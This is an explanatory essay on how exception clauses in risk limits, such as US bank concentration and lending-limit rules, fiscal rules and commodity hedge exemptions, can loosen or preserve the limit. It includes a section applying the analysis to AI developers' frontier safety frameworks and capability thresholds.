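# Exception clauses in quantitative risk limits: how open-ended ones undo the limit and how bounded ones preserve it

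## What a risk limit is, what an exception is, and when an exception is open-ended

A quantitative risk limit is a rule that sets a measurable level of risk and attaches a consequence to exceeding it. Banking law limits how much a bank may lend to one borrower, fiscal rules limit government deficits, and some artificial intelligence developers have published model capability levels above which they promise stronger safeguards. Such limits usually come with an exception clause, which specifies who may exceed the limit, in what circumstances and by how much. The clause can matter as much as the number because exceptions can raise the effective limit, the level that exposure reaches when exceptions are included. If a bank may lend one borrower 25 percent of its capital but regularly gets permission to lend 40 percent, its effective limit is 40 percent.

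A quantitative risk limit caps an amount, such as how much a bank may lend to one borrower. *Challenges in supervising banks' large exposures* (Pozdyshev, Svoronos and van Zyl, 2023) explains that the international standard for such lending aims to let a bank survive the failure of any single borrower, or of a group of borrowers likely to fail together. Ordinary capital requirements do not ensure this, because they assume that a bank has spread its lending widely. Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion after Archegos, a private investment firm, defaulted in March 2021. Among other failings, the bank had ignored persistent breaches of its limits on the firm.

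### Two exception clauses side by side

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 the US Congress barred any financial company from taking over another company if the combined firm would hold more than 10 percent of the liabilities of the whole financial sector. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, turned that bar into Regulation XX. The exceptions stand in section 251.4 of the eCFR's *Concentration Limit (Regulation XX)* (2014), the government's online edition of the rule. A company needs the prior written consent of the Federal Reserve's Board, and it can ask on three grounds only:

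- the target is an insured bank or savings institution in default or in danger of default;
- the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, is assisting the purchase;
- the purchase adds no more than $2 billion to the company's liabilities, counting its other purchases on this same ground in the previous twelve months.

The Board has 90 days to decide, but may extend that period, and it considers whether the purchase could threaten financial stability. The Board has consented in advance to purchases that together add no more than $100 million in twelve months, and for these the company need only send a notice within ten days of closing.

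Texas has a very different clause. Under the Texas Finance Code's *Lending Limits*, a state bank may not lend one person more than 25 percent of its unimpaired capital and surplus (roughly, the owners' funds that absorb losses) without prior written approval from the state's banking commissioner. The Texas Administrative Code's *Other Exceptions* (rule 12.8, 1996) governs that approval and lets the commissioner grant an exception to any legal lending limit "based on extenuating facts and circumstances".

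The rule does list six things for the commissioner to consider: the transaction itself; the effect on the bank's capital and soundness, including what would happen if the borrower defaulted; the effect on the diversification of its loans; the competence of its management; the value and marketability of the collateral; and the extenuating facts, in light of the purpose of lending limits. These are sensible factors, but no finding on any of them obliges the commissioner to refuse. For instance, the commissioner must consider what a default would do to the bank's capital, but no amount of damage rules the loan out. The sixth factor refers back to the phrase it should define. The purpose doesn't help much either. The Texas Administrative Code's *Purpose and Scope* (1996) gives it as preventing excessive loans to one person or connected group and promoting diversification, and almost any exception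 to a per-borrower cap works against both.

### Exemptions, waivers, breaches and amendments

Several different things can put a bank, a government or a developer above a limit, and people often call all of them exceptions.

An exemption is a standing exception for a whole class of cases. The Texas Finance Code contains fifteen. One covers the part of a debt that is fully secured by a deposit in the lending bank. Some exemptions have their own ceilings. For example, loans against warehouse receipts for readily marketable goods may reach 50 percent of the bank's capital and surplus. Regulation XX also has exemptions, but they are in its definitions, not in section 251.4. Its definition of "covered acquisition", for example, excludes shares that a lender acquires while collecting a debt.

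The Federal Reserve's *Concentration Limits on Large Financial Companies* (2014), the notice that explains the final rule, records a commenter's warning that two proposed exemptions would open a loophole that Congress had not provided. One covered debt collection and the other merchant banking, in which a financial company buys into a nonfinancial business as an investment. The Board kept the debt collection exemption but dropped the merchant banking one wherever the investment brings control of the business. It reasoned that a lender ends up with a defaulting borrower's shares without having sought them, and typically must sell them within five years, whereas a merchant bank chooses its investments.

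A waiver is an exception granted on request for a single case. Section 251.4 and rule 12.8 mainly authorize waivers, but the Board's advance consent for purchases under $100 million is more like an exemption, because nobody decides each case individually.

A breach means exceeding the limit without an exception, and it can happen to a bank that has done nothing new. Take a bank with $100 million of capital, a cap of 25 percent and a loan of $24 million to one firm. If losses elsewhere cut its capital to $90 million, the cap falls to $22.5 million and the unchanged loan is now $1.5 million too large. Pozdyshev and colleagues, who interviewed ten supervisory authorities, found that jurisdictions most often attributed breaches beyond a bank's control to an unexpected fall in capital. In such cases the supervisor generally asks for a plan and allows some time to carry it out. From then on the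 bank is over the limit with permission, which makes breaches and exceptions harder to distinguish in practice.

An escape clause suspends a limit during a defined emergency. The term comes from public finance, where a severe recession may temporarily release a government from its deficit ceiling. A temporary limit increase raises the permitted level for a while but leaves the rule in force. The second half of rule 12.8 provides for such an increase. If a bank's core capital has fallen so far that the bank can no longer operate effectively or serve its customers, the commissioner may give it "temporary permission" to lend above its limit. Because the limit shrinks with the bank's capital, this permission lets a weakened bank risk a larger share of its remaining capital on one borrower. The rule does not specify how long the permission may last.

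An amendment changes the number itself, for everyone and with no end date. According to the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, Congress raised the limit on a national bank's lending to a single borrower from 10 to 15 percent of the bank's capital and surplus, and added new exceptions in the same law. The OCC put the change into effect in April 1983. After such an amendment, a loan of 12 percent needs no exception, so it will not appear on any list of exceptions.

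### The parts of an exception clause

One can divide any exception clause into eight parts. The table shows what each part determines and how well the two clauses handle it. For rule 12.8, the table covers the general power, not the emergency provision.

| Part | What it settles | Regulation XX, section 251.4 | Texas rule 12.8(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Which facts justify an exception | Tight: three listed grounds | Open: "extenuating facts and circumstances", with six factors to weigh |
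| Approver | Who decides | Tight: the Board, in writing and beforehand, except for the smallest purchases | Tight: the commissioner, in writing and beforehand |
| Size | How far past the limit | Partial: $2 billion in twelve months on one ground, no ceiling on the other two | None |
| Duration | How long the exception lasts | None | None |
| Cost | What the user of the exception pays or gives up | None beyond paperwork | None stated |
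| Record | What the user or approver writes down, and who sees it | Partial: a written request or notice, with no duty to publish | Partial: an application and written approval, with no duty to publish |
| Return path | The dated steps back under the limit | None | None stated |
| Sanction | What follows misuse | Present: a ban on evasion, and possible forced sale | None stated |

The federal clause sets no end date for an exception and no path back under the limit, because a company that buys another under an exception keeps it. The $2 billion allowance applies to a rolling twelve-month window, so a company above the limit could in principle add $20 billion over a decade if the Board consented each time. A Texas loan, by contrast, ends when the borrower repays it. The Federal Reserve (2014) estimated that 40 institutions would spend a total of 100 hours a year on all the regulation's filings,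 or two and a half hours each.

The clauses differ mainly in the first row. Suppose a company already at the 10 percent limit wants to buy a healthy bank, without FDIC assistance, and the purchase would add $3 billion to its liabilities. Anyone who knows those facts can tell that section 251.4 does not cover the purchase. It is hard to describe a loan that falls as clearly outside rule 12.8. The clear test in section 251.4 also makes the lack of a ceiling on failing-bank purchases less alarming than it looks, because a buyer cannot meet the test just by asking. The failing institution's federal regulator must first find it in default or in danger of default.

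The wording of rule 12.8 determines what a commissioner may do, so it isn't evidence that Texas commissioners have been generous. A cautious commissioner could refuse nearly every request, and because a bank cannot appeal a refusal, the commissioner has some protection against pressure. But that caution would come from the person in office rather than from the rule. Texas takes another approach with credit unions that lend outside their own general policies. The Texas Administrative Code's *Exceptions to the General Lending Policies* makes the board responsible for written standards for reviewing and approving such loans.

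An exception is open-ended if it lacks testable grounds, any bound on size or time, or any consequence for misuse. A bounded exception has testable grounds, an accountable approver, a maximum size and duration, a public record and a duty to return to the limit. Rule 12.8(a) is open-ended on all three counts. Section 251.4 falls between the two types because it has firm grounds and a sanction but no end date.

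Bank regulation already includes the parts that both clauses lack. Pozdyshev and colleagues report that supervisors usually give a bank one to three months to get back under its large-exposure limit, and that European guidelines set a normal maximum of one year. Mexico makes a bank deduct the excess from its capital. Kazakhstan punishes repeated breaches with a fine of up to 1 percent of the exposures concerned.

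### Why limits have exceptions at all

A numerical limit set in advance will be wrong in some cases. The failing-bank ground exists because a bank's collapse can cost the deposit insurance fund a great deal, and selling the bank to another firm may avoid some or all of that cost, even if the only ready buyer is already very large. In that situation, the 10 percent limit could harm the financial stability that Congress enacted it to protect.

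Congress drew the exception slightly too narrowly. The statute covered failing "banks", a term that left out savings associations and several other kinds of insured institution. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a body of US regulators, pointed out that the reason for the exception applied equally to these institutions, and the Federal Reserve extended it to them. One commenter wanted $5 billion instead of the $2 billion figure, and another asked for further empirical analysis. The Federal Reserve kept $2 billion, relying on a 2012 merger decision in which it had given purchases of less than $2 billion of assets as an example of deals it might presume harmless. Since the older figure counted assets and the new one counts liabilities, $2 billion is best read as a reasonable convention.

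Another practical argument for exceptions is that a rule without them tends to be broken or repealed, because people will not tolerate a plainly bad result for long. The banking evidence for this is suggestive at best. Pozdyshev and colleagues note that supervisors may hesitate to impose harsh measures on a bank that breaks its exposure limit but still meets its solvency and liquidity requirements, which suggests that officials make informal allowances when they think the formal penalty is excessive. A written exception at least makes such allowances visible. But a looser clause is not necessarily better, because an exception without bounds gives everyone subject to the limit a reason to ask for it.

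### Caps and capability thresholds

Bank regulation also contains another kind of limit, a threshold that triggers a duty. Under the international standard, an exposure that reaches 10 percent of a bank's core capital counts as "large", and the bank must report it to the supervisor. The bank may lawfully exceed 10 percent. The cap is a separate, higher number, and a bank must report even large exposures that are exempt from it.

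Limits on AI models are mostly thresholds in this sense. A capability threshold is a stated level of what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, above which the developer must apply stronger safeguards or stop. A developer that builds a model above the threshold breaks the rule only if it goes ahead without those safeguards, so any exception is an exception to the duty to apply them or stop.

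Developers set out these thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie levels of capability to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, counts twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of these policies contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for holding back a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. In OpenAI's framework, which follows the usual design, the company commits not to deploy a model at its "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development as well. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one and follow it. Some frameworks, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, have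 also had clauses that let the developer relax its safeguards in response to what competitors do.

The eight parts of an exception clause carry over to these frameworks, but two of them, size and the return path, change their meaning. Size has to describe which safeguards are missing, for which model and for which users, rather than an amount over a limit. A bank can get back under its cap by selling part of a loan, but a developer cannot easily remove part of what a model can do, so it has to return by installing the missing safeguards by a set date or withdrawing the model. If the developer has already released the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) for anyone to download, withdrawing the model does not remove the copies people have downloaded.

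These thresholds are also harder to measure than a bank's exposure, which is a sum of money, because most of them are descriptions in words. Microsoft says in its framework that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes xAI and Magic as unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. When a threshold is written in words, the developer must first judge whether the model has crossed it. If the developer decides that it has not, the duty never arises and the developer needs no exception.

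## How unlimited exceptions undo a limit: the arithmetic and the incentives

How far an exception clause raises the effective limit depends on how much people want to exceed the number and how often the approver agrees. Let L be the limit, X the exposure that a lender or trading desk would choose if nothing stopped it, and p the probability that the approver grants a request. Average exposure is then:

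E[min(X, L)] + p · E[max(X − L, 0)]

E stands for the average over all possible cases. E[min(X, L)] is the average desired exposure that fits under the limit, and E[max(X − L, 0)] is the average excess. If the approver refuses every request, p is 0 and the excess disappears. If the approver grants every request, p is 1 and the two terms add up to E[X], the average exposure with no limit. In between, the limit removes a fraction 1 − p of the excess, so if the approver grants nine requests in ten, the limit has a tenth of the effect it would have without exceptions.

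If every request for an exception is approved (p = 1), the limit stops being a cap and becomes a reporting threshold, like the 10 percent level for large exposures. It may still have some use, because people have to apply to exceed it and somebody learns what they are doing.

An average can also make an exception clause look safer than it is. Unless the clause sets a maximum size, the largest possible exposure is the largest that anyone wants, however rarely exceptions are granted. A single approved loan of 60 percent of capital may defeat the purpose of a lending cap, no matter how many similar requests the approver refused. Even an approver who refuses nine in ten requests, deciding each independently, has a 52 percent chance of granting at least one out of seven.

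The formula treats p as a constant. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) made a similar assumption about central banks in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*. Their policymaker forms the best possible plan and then abandons it with a constant probability, so full commitment and full discretion are the two ends of one scale. With exceptions, though, approvers may be more generous when recent results have been good, and applicants may ask for more once they know that the approver is generous. Both would push exposure above what the formula gives for a fixed p and X.

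### Ten desks in a calm year and in a boom

Suppose a bank has ten trading desks, each with a limit of 100, for a nominal total of 1,000. In a calm year, one desk wants 150 and the others want no more than 100. In a boom, seven desks want 180. The approver grants 90 percent of requests in both years.

| | Calm year | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Desks that want more than 100 | 1 | 7 |
| Excess they want | 50 | 560 |
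| Expected excess at 90% approval | 45 | 504 |
| Most that a 10% cap on total excess allows | 100 | 100 |

The approver is no more lenient in the boom than in the calm year, but the expected excess is eleven times as large in the boom. Again assuming the approver decides each case independently, there is also a 48 percent chance that all seven desks have their requests approved, which would bring the excess to the full 560.

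If booms come one year in ten, the excess averages about 91 a year, or roughly 9 percent of the nominal total. A board that looked only at the average might think this acceptable, but more than half of the excess comes in boom years, when the desks are most exposed.

Capping the total excess at 10 percent of the nominal total allows an excess of 100, which does not affect the calm year and cuts the boom year's excess from 504 to 100. To get the same result by refusing requests, the approver would have to grant about 18 percent of them instead of 90 percent, in the year when business looks best and the desks have the strongest case for exceptions.

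Requests cluster because applicants respond to the same conditions. When the market rises, all the desks expect higher returns, so they all want larger positions at once. The risks from the seven excesses are therefore linked, since a fall in prices that hurts one desk will probably hurt the other six. An approver who reviews each request on its own merits can miss this combined risk, because each file shows only one desk's extra 80 rather than the total of 560.

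Clustering is not in itself a sign of abuse. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) cites evidence that governments tend to break their fiscal limits when spending pressures are unexpectedly high, and in a recession those pressures may reflect real need. The desks have a weaker excuse, because their appetite for profit peaks in a boom. In either case, the clause is used most in years of stress or excitement, so a test of its bounds should use those years rather than an average one.

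### Why an approver grants bad exceptions

Approvers grant 90 percent of these requests, though a careful approver would presumably refuse many of them. This may be partly because approvers do not bear all the losses they allow.

An exception might earn a bank 2 million but carry a 1 percent chance of losing 500 million. The expected loss is 5 million, so the bank would lose 3 million on average and should refuse. But the approver may get credit for the whole 2 million and bear only a fifth of any loss, with shareholders, creditors or a deposit insurer absorbing the rest. The approver's expected loss is then 1 million, so granting the exception looks like a gain of 1 million to the approver.

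The error arises because the approver's share of the gain differs from their share of the loss. An approver who received a fifth of both would compare a gain of 0.4 million with a loss of 1 million and refuse, as the bank would want. An approver who gets full credit for the gain decides correctly only if they bear at least 40 percent of the loss (2 million divided by 5 million). Unequal shares can also make an approver too strict. A public official who gets no credit for a good exception but all the blame for a bad one has a reason to refuse every request, including those that would do more good than harm.

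Experience doesn't easily correct the mistake. If the bank grants fifty such exceptions and their outcomes are independent, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of them goes wrong. The approver would then have a record of 100 million in gains and no losses, although the expected loss on the fifty was 250 million. From that record, the approver could easily conclude that the chance of a loss was 0.3 percent instead of 1 percent. At 0.3 percent, the expected loss on each exception is only 1.5 million, less than the 2 million gain, so even someone who bore the whole loss would approve.

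### The ratchet

So far each exception has left the limit unchanged. The effect is much larger if people measure each new exception from the level the last one allowed. With a limit of 100 and exceptions of 10 percent, the level after n exceptions is 100 × 1.1ⁿ. The first exception raises it to 110 and the second to 121. After eight applicants have each asked for only 10 percent more, it is about 214, more than double the original limit.

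A maximum size doesn't stop this ratchet if the clause measures the size from the current level. With an original limit of 100 and a 10 percent maximum, seven successive exceptions would allow exposure of about 195. Changing a few words so that the clause measures from the original limit would hold exposure at 110, however many exceptions the approver grants. Requiring a return to the original limit before the next request would have the same effect.

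An exception can become a precedent without anyone deciding that it should. Halac and Yared mention Chile, where the government broke its fiscal rule in 2009 and the next administration kept ignoring it despite criticism. Competitors can also loosen their limits step by step if each one treats another's departure from a limit as the new normal.

### Whether a new exception is a new rule

Exceptions that move a limit from 100 to 195 have changed the limit, even if its text is the same. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made a general version of this argument in "Exceptions" (1991). Finkelstein's *When the Rule Swallows the Exception* (2000) quotes his conclusion that anyone who adds an exception to a rule is "simply changing it". On Schauer's view, an exception is continuous with the rule it qualifies, and whether a condition appears as part of the rule or as an exception often depends on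 which words the language has. *Allowing for Exceptions*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a book on the subject by Luis Duarte d'Almeida, gives an example. The rule "No fornication" needs no exception only because English has a word for sex outside marriage. Without that word, the rule would need an "unless" clause for married couples.

Drafters of financial limits have the same choice of wording. Regulation XX, for instance, exempts debt collection through a definition rather than in its section on exceptions. The placement doesn't change the effective limit, because an acquisition adds the same liabilities either way. But anyone who measures the effective limit by counting approvals will miss acquisitions that fall outside the definition, because nobody has to approve them. X therefore has to include all the exposure that the limit was meant to control, not just the exposure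 that counts under the text.

Finkelstein argues that the choice is more than a matter of style. In criminal law, a legislature can make the absence of self-defense part of the definition of murder or treat self-defense as a separate defense. She argues that if this choice is up to the legislature, the presumption of innocence loses most of its content, because it applies to the elements of the offense. She also thinks Schauer's account leaves no room for exceptions, because recognizing an exception is supposed to preserve the rule rather than change it.

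The objection partly holds for risk limits, because where a condition is placed can decide who has to justify the risk. If a rule bars "imprudent" loans above 25 percent of capital, a supervisor may have to show that a loan was imprudent. If it bars all loans above 25 percent unless the supervisor approves, the bank has to justify the loan first. Schauer's point still holds for the size of the risk, which is the same under both wordings if the same loans go ahead.

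Schauer also wrote, in a book published the same year, that rules may have exceptions and remain rules, but not if a decision-maker may add exceptions on the spot "in light of the full range of otherwise applicable factors". The general power in Texas rule 12.8 comes close to this description, because the six factors that the banking commissioner considers are largely those that anyone would weigh in deciding whether to allow the loan if there were no limit.

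This may be too strict as a claim about rules in general. Finkelstein quotes the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who held that a rule ending with "unless" is still a rule even if nobody can list all its exceptions, and Holton takes up the same claim in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. Schauer himself allowed that a judge might set a rule aside when following it would produce an absurd result. A limit with exceptions only for absurd cases has a very low p and can bind almost everyone almost all the time. The phrase "extenuating facts and circumstances" contains no presumption in favor of the limit, so whether p is 0.02 or 0.9 depends on the commissioner.

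### Exceptions at a price

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which someone makes a plan knowing they will later want to depart from it. Monetary policy is the standard case. A government wants people to expect low inflation, but once they do, it has an incentive to let inflation rise to stimulate output. People foresee this, so they expect higher inflation from the start.

Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) starts from the well-known proposal that a government appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds poorly to output shocks. In Lohmann's model, the government can dismiss the banker but incurs a loss by doing so. After an ordinary shock, dismissal isn't worth that loss, so the banker can keep to the low-inflation policy. After an extreme shock, the threat of dismissal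 becomes credible and forces the banker to accommodate the shock.

Under this arrangement, the government overrides the policy only when doing so is worth more than the penalty, so no one has to define an emergency in advance. The same logic would have stopped the bad exception described earlier, because an applicant who had to give up 3 million to use an exception worth 2 million would not request it. But if the government can dismiss the banker without penalty, the commitment disappears, and if the penalty is prohibitively large, the banker can ignore even a catastrophe.

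### Commitment against flexibility

In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) let society decide in advance which options to remove, instead of penalizing departures. Their main model concerns a person who knows they will be tempted to save too little, but the paper shows that the model also applies to a government that tends to overspend.

In that version, citizens value public services g and private consumption c according to θU(g) + W(c), where θ measures how badly the country needs public services this year. The government maximizes (1/β)θU(g) + W(c), where β is less than 1, so it acts as if every need were greater than it is. Only the government observes θ. Needs have a known upper bound, society cannot make payments that depend on θ, and the government cannot break the rule society sets.

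Under these assumptions a cap on spending is always part of the best rule. Suppose that θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and that β is 0.8, so the government inflates every need by a quarter. When the true need is above 1.2, the government wants the spending that would suit a need above 1.5, which is more than citizens would choose even in the worst year possible. In that range there is no reason to defer to its judgment. The best cap binds earlier still, because of a condition that fixes the need θₚ at which it starts to bind:

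θₚ / β = average of θ over all needs at or above θₚ

In the example θₚ is 1.0, since 1.0/0.8 is 1.25 and the average need between 1.0 and 1.5 is also 1.25. The government spends as it likes when the need is below 1.0, and above that it always spends what citizens would choose for a need of 1.25. This is too little when the need is 1.5 and too much when it is 1.1. Society cannot tell these two years apart, because a government with a need of 1.1 would claim 1.5, so it accepts both errors.

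If a clause let the government exceed the cap whenever it reported a high need, the government would use it whenever it wanted to spend more than the cap allowed, because nobody else can observe the need. Spending would return to its level with no cap, which is the case of p = 1. In this model, then, an exception that depends only on the applicant's word has the same effect as abolishing the cap.

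How tight the cap should be depends on the bias. If β is 0.9 in the same example, the cap binds only for needs above about 1.23. At β = 0.5, the best rule requires the government to spend the same amount every year. With no bias (β = 1), citizens do best with no cap.

A simple cap is the best rule only if needs are distributed in a certain way. Roughly, the probability of higher needs must not fall too steeply in the range where the government is free to choose. Many common distributions meet this condition, including the even spread in the example. Amador and colleagues show that when the condition fails, a more complicated rule does better, such as one that forbids some middling amounts while allowing smaller and larger ones.

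### When the government can break the rule

Real governments can break their own rules, so Halac and Yared let the government in their model borrow any feasible amount b. Society can only threaten a penalty P, which has a maximum and hurts society as well as the government. Social welfare is θU + δ(V − P), where U is the value of spending now, V is the value of the future given the debt, and δ discounts the future. The government maximizes θU + βδ(V − P). Because β is below 1, the government gives too little weight to the future and to the penalty.

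Because penalties hurt everyone, society does best with either no penalty or the largest one available. Under a condition on the distribution of needs, the best rule is a deficit limit with the maximum penalty for any breach. The government borrows what it likes when its needs are low, and exactly up to the limit when they are higher. If penalties are weak enough and extreme needs are rare, the best limit is one that the government breaks in years of extreme need, taking the full penalty.

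The rule is working as intended when a government breaches it in this way. A limit so loose that no government would ever want to break it would avoid the penalty in a few extreme years but permit overspending in many ordinary ones. Halac and Yared note that their rule can be read as an escape clause that is open in specific circumstances and followed by a penalty. As in Lohmann's model, the government accepts a loss when it departs from the rule, and departs only when the need is great.

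As the maximum penalty for breaking a limit shrinks, the best limit becomes looser and the government breaks it more often, until at a penalty of zero the government has full flexibility. Having no penalty for misuse therefore has the same effect as having an approver who never refuses. Tightening a limit without strengthening its enforcement can backfire, because it leads to more breaches and therefore more penalties, which hurt everyone.

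Two of the model's assumptions matter for exception clauses. The first is that society will carry out its threat. A regulator who can waive the limit can often waive the penalty too, and a penalty that everyone expects the regulator to waive is in effect zero. The second is that penalties hurt society, which the all-or-nothing result depends on. If penalties hurt only the government, graded ones would be better and could in principle produce exactly the spending that citizens want. A fee that a bank pays for extra exposure is closer to this case than to a sanction that damages the whole economy, so the model is not an argument against charging a small fee for small exceptions.

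Halac and Yared also consider a version with no outside enforcer, where the rule has to sustain itself over time. In that version, the penalty for a breach is a temporary period of overspending. This resembles the aftermath of Chile's breach, except that in the model the overspending ends and the rule resumes, which doesn't happen with a ratchet.

### When discretion beats a strict cap

None of these models supports a rule without exceptions, because a strict cap also leads to errors when it rules out good opportunities. These errors are easy to overlook because a refused opportunity leaves no loss on the books.

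Suppose that half of the requests a bank receives are sound and worth 2 million each, and that the other half lose 3 million each on average, like the bad exception above. Under a strict cap, the bank refuses them all and earns nothing from them. An approver who grants 90 percent of the sound requests and 20 percent of the unsound ones earns the bank an average of 0.6 million per request received. An approver who grants 90 percent of both kinds loses it an average of 0.45 million per request received. In this example, discretion beats the cap only if the approver can tell sound requests from unsound ones well enough.

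The comparison also depends on how well the limit is set. If the limit is so tight that nine requests in ten are sound, even the undiscriminating approver gains 1.35 million per request. A very high approval rate may therefore mean that the approver is careless or that the limit is too low. If the limit is too low, raising it openly is usually better than granting the same exception repeatedly, because applicants save effort and the remaining requests are the ones worth examining. However, these gains are averages, and a bank with 400 million of capital cannot survive a loss of 500 million, so it needs a maximum size even if its approver is excellent.

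The models support discretion in several other circumstances. Halac and Yared (2014) point out that a fiscal constitution cannot prescribe a policy for every contingency, so some discretion may be best. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2002), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, weigh the same considerations for a central bank that knows more about the economy than the public does but is tempted to stimulate it. An official's private knowledge is more worth using when the official's aims are closer to society's.

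The case for a cap in Amador and colleagues' model also depends on needs having an upper bound. They illustrate the unbounded case with a Pareto distribution, in which extreme values are rare but have no ceiling. When β is 0.8, full flexibility is best if the distribution's exponent is below 5, meaning that extreme needs are relatively common. At 5 or above, the best rule allows no flexibility. A modest change in beliefs about rare events can therefore reverse the recommendation, and there is usually too little data on such events to settle which belief is right. This justifies less confidence in strict caps in fields where nobody knows how bad the worst case could be. It gives little support to unlimited exceptions, though, because the result still depends on the decision-maker's bias being known and moderate.

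Discretion can also work when emergencies differ greatly from ordinary years. Amador and colleagues find that if there are only two possible levels of need and the government's bias is mild enough, the government can choose freely between two spending levels and will pick the right one. The emergency level is so far above what the government wants in a normal year that it has no reason to fake an emergency. The result fails when needs vary continuously, because the government can then always claim that the year is slightly worse than it is.

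The conflict between commitment and flexibility arises because only the government can observe the need. Amador and colleagues say that if an outside party could observe and verify the need, society could write it into the rule and avoid the temptation altogether. A well-informed and accountable approver does something similar by checking the applicant's claim before granting the exception. In the spending example, a government with a need of 1.5 could then get the extra money, but one with a need of 1.1 that claimed 1.5 would not.

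## The grounds for an exception: lists, tests and vague words

An approver can catch a false claim of need only when the clause depends on a fact the approver can check, such as whether a bank has failed. A word like "extenuating" does not provide such a fact, because two honest people can read the same file and disagree about whether it applies.

A ground for an exception is testable when an outsider can observe whether it holds, the applicant cannot bring it about, the list of grounds is closed, and the applicant carries the burden of proof. A case that fits none of the listed grounds therefore gets no exception, and a doubtful case is refused.

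An observable ground can still require judgment. Finding that a bank is in danger of default takes a lot of judgment, but the regulator makes that finding, not the applicant. Observable grounds lose some accuracy. "National output has fallen for two quarters in a row" is easier to check than "the economy is in a severe recession", but it misses a four-month collapse and counts a long, shallow dip that few people would call severe. Drafters accept some of these errors so that applicants cannot qualify by argument alone.

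If applicants can bring about the ground for an exception, the clause gives them a reason to do so. Suppose a factory may exceed its emission limit whenever its filter is out of service. The factory decides how well to maintain the filter, so it can gain permission to exceed the limit by neglecting maintenance. A ground outside the applicant's control avoids this problem but may be hard to observe. One example is a competitor's conduct, which some AI developers' frameworks use as a ground.

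A list of grounds that ends with a phrase such as "or other appropriate circumstances" is as broad as that phrase, however narrow the other entries are. A closed list will leave out some deserving cases, as Congress left out failing savings associations when it wrote the exception for failing banks. But somebody then has to add those cases to the list openly, for everyone, instead of stretching the meaning of a word for one applicant.

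The burden of proof matters most when evidence is weak. Suppose an approver receives 100 requests, and the evidence proves the ground in 20 cases, disproves it in 20 and is inconclusive in 60. The approver grants 20 requests if applicants must prove the ground, but 80 if it must grant every request it cannot disprove. The approval rate p rises from 0.2 to 0.8 although the ground and the evidence are the same.

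### Wheat futures and the meaning of "hedger"

A wheat futures contract on the Chicago Board of Trade is an agreement to buy or sell 5,000 bushels at a later date for a price fixed now. US regulation limits how many of these contracts a speculator may hold, because a very large position could distort the price. Commercial hedgers, who use futures to offset a risk in their ordinary business, can get an exemption.

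A grain elevator with 10 million bushels of wheat in storage is the kind of firm the exemption was meant for. If the price of wheat falls by a dollar, the elevator loses $10 million. If it has sold 2,000 futures contracts, which cover the same 10 million bushels, it gains $10 million on those, which offsets the loss. The ground for its exemption is easy to test because an inspector can measure the grain, and the elevator cannot justify a larger position without acquiring more wheat.

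The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, extended such exemptions to financial firms hedging index products. A commodity index tracks the prices of a basket of futures. A bank can sell a pension fund a swap, a contract under which the bank pays the fund if the index rises. The bank would then lose money if wheat became more expensive, so it buys wheat futures to offset that risk.

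The bank is right to call this a hedge, because the futures offset a real risk. But that risk began with the pension fund's bet on prices, and if the fund had bought the futures itself, its position would have counted as speculation. Suppose the limit is 5,000 contracts and the fund wants exposure equal to 20,000. The fund can buy only 5,000 contracts directly, but if it buys a swap from an exempt bank, the bank can hold all 20,000 as a hedge. The bank's position is then limited only by how much exposure its customers want.

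A bank that sells swaps differs from a firm that handles wheat mainly in that it can create the ground for its own exemption, which it does each time it sells another swap. Outsiders can still see the swaps, since they are written contracts, and the burden of proof can stay with the bank. Neither safeguard helps much, because a bank that sells more swaps can honestly prove that it needs more futures. The word "hedge" was precise enough for firms that handled wheat, but it also covered the banks' swap business, which had little to do with the reason for the exemption.

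In June 2009 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in *Excessive Speculation in the Wheat Market* that large index traders had made wheat futures too expensive. The subcommittee also blamed them for a large "carry", meaning that contracts for later delivery cost much more than contracts for earlier delivery, and for a wide gap between futures prices and the price of actual wheat. The two prices should meet when a contract expires, because the holder can then take delivery of the grain. If they don't, farmers and grain elevators cannot rely on futures to offset changes in the price of their wheat.

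CFTC chairman Gary Gensler (2009), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*, called the report "a timely and significant contribution" to the debate about index trading and promised to consider its recommendations carefully. But Irwin (2009), an agricultural economist at the University of Illinois, disputed the claim that index funds had distorted wheat prices in *Speculation in Commodity Markets* and treated it as an old, recurring argument.

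It is hard to tell whether index buying raises prices, because strong demand for food and fuel may both raise prices and attract investors to commodities. Sellers who know that an index trader buys mechanically, whatever the price, may meet its demand without much change in price. But if few traders are willing to sell, the same buying could push the price up.

The exemption was a poor fit whether or not index positions distort prices. If they do, it let in the kind of trading that the limit was supposed to contain. If they are harmless, the CFTC had a good argument for a higher limit, or for a separate limit for index traders, but not for giving them the same exemption as grain elevators. Either limit would still have capped the size of their positions.

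In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress moved the definition of a hedge back toward physical trade by tying it to transactions in the physical commodity. The CFTC's 2020 position-limits rule then stopped counting as hedges the futures that a dealer buys to offset a purely financial swap. A dealer can still qualify for an exemption if its swap customer is hedging a physical business. That exemption depends on the customer's risk, which the dealer cannot create by selling another product.

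### Clean Air Act exemptions by email

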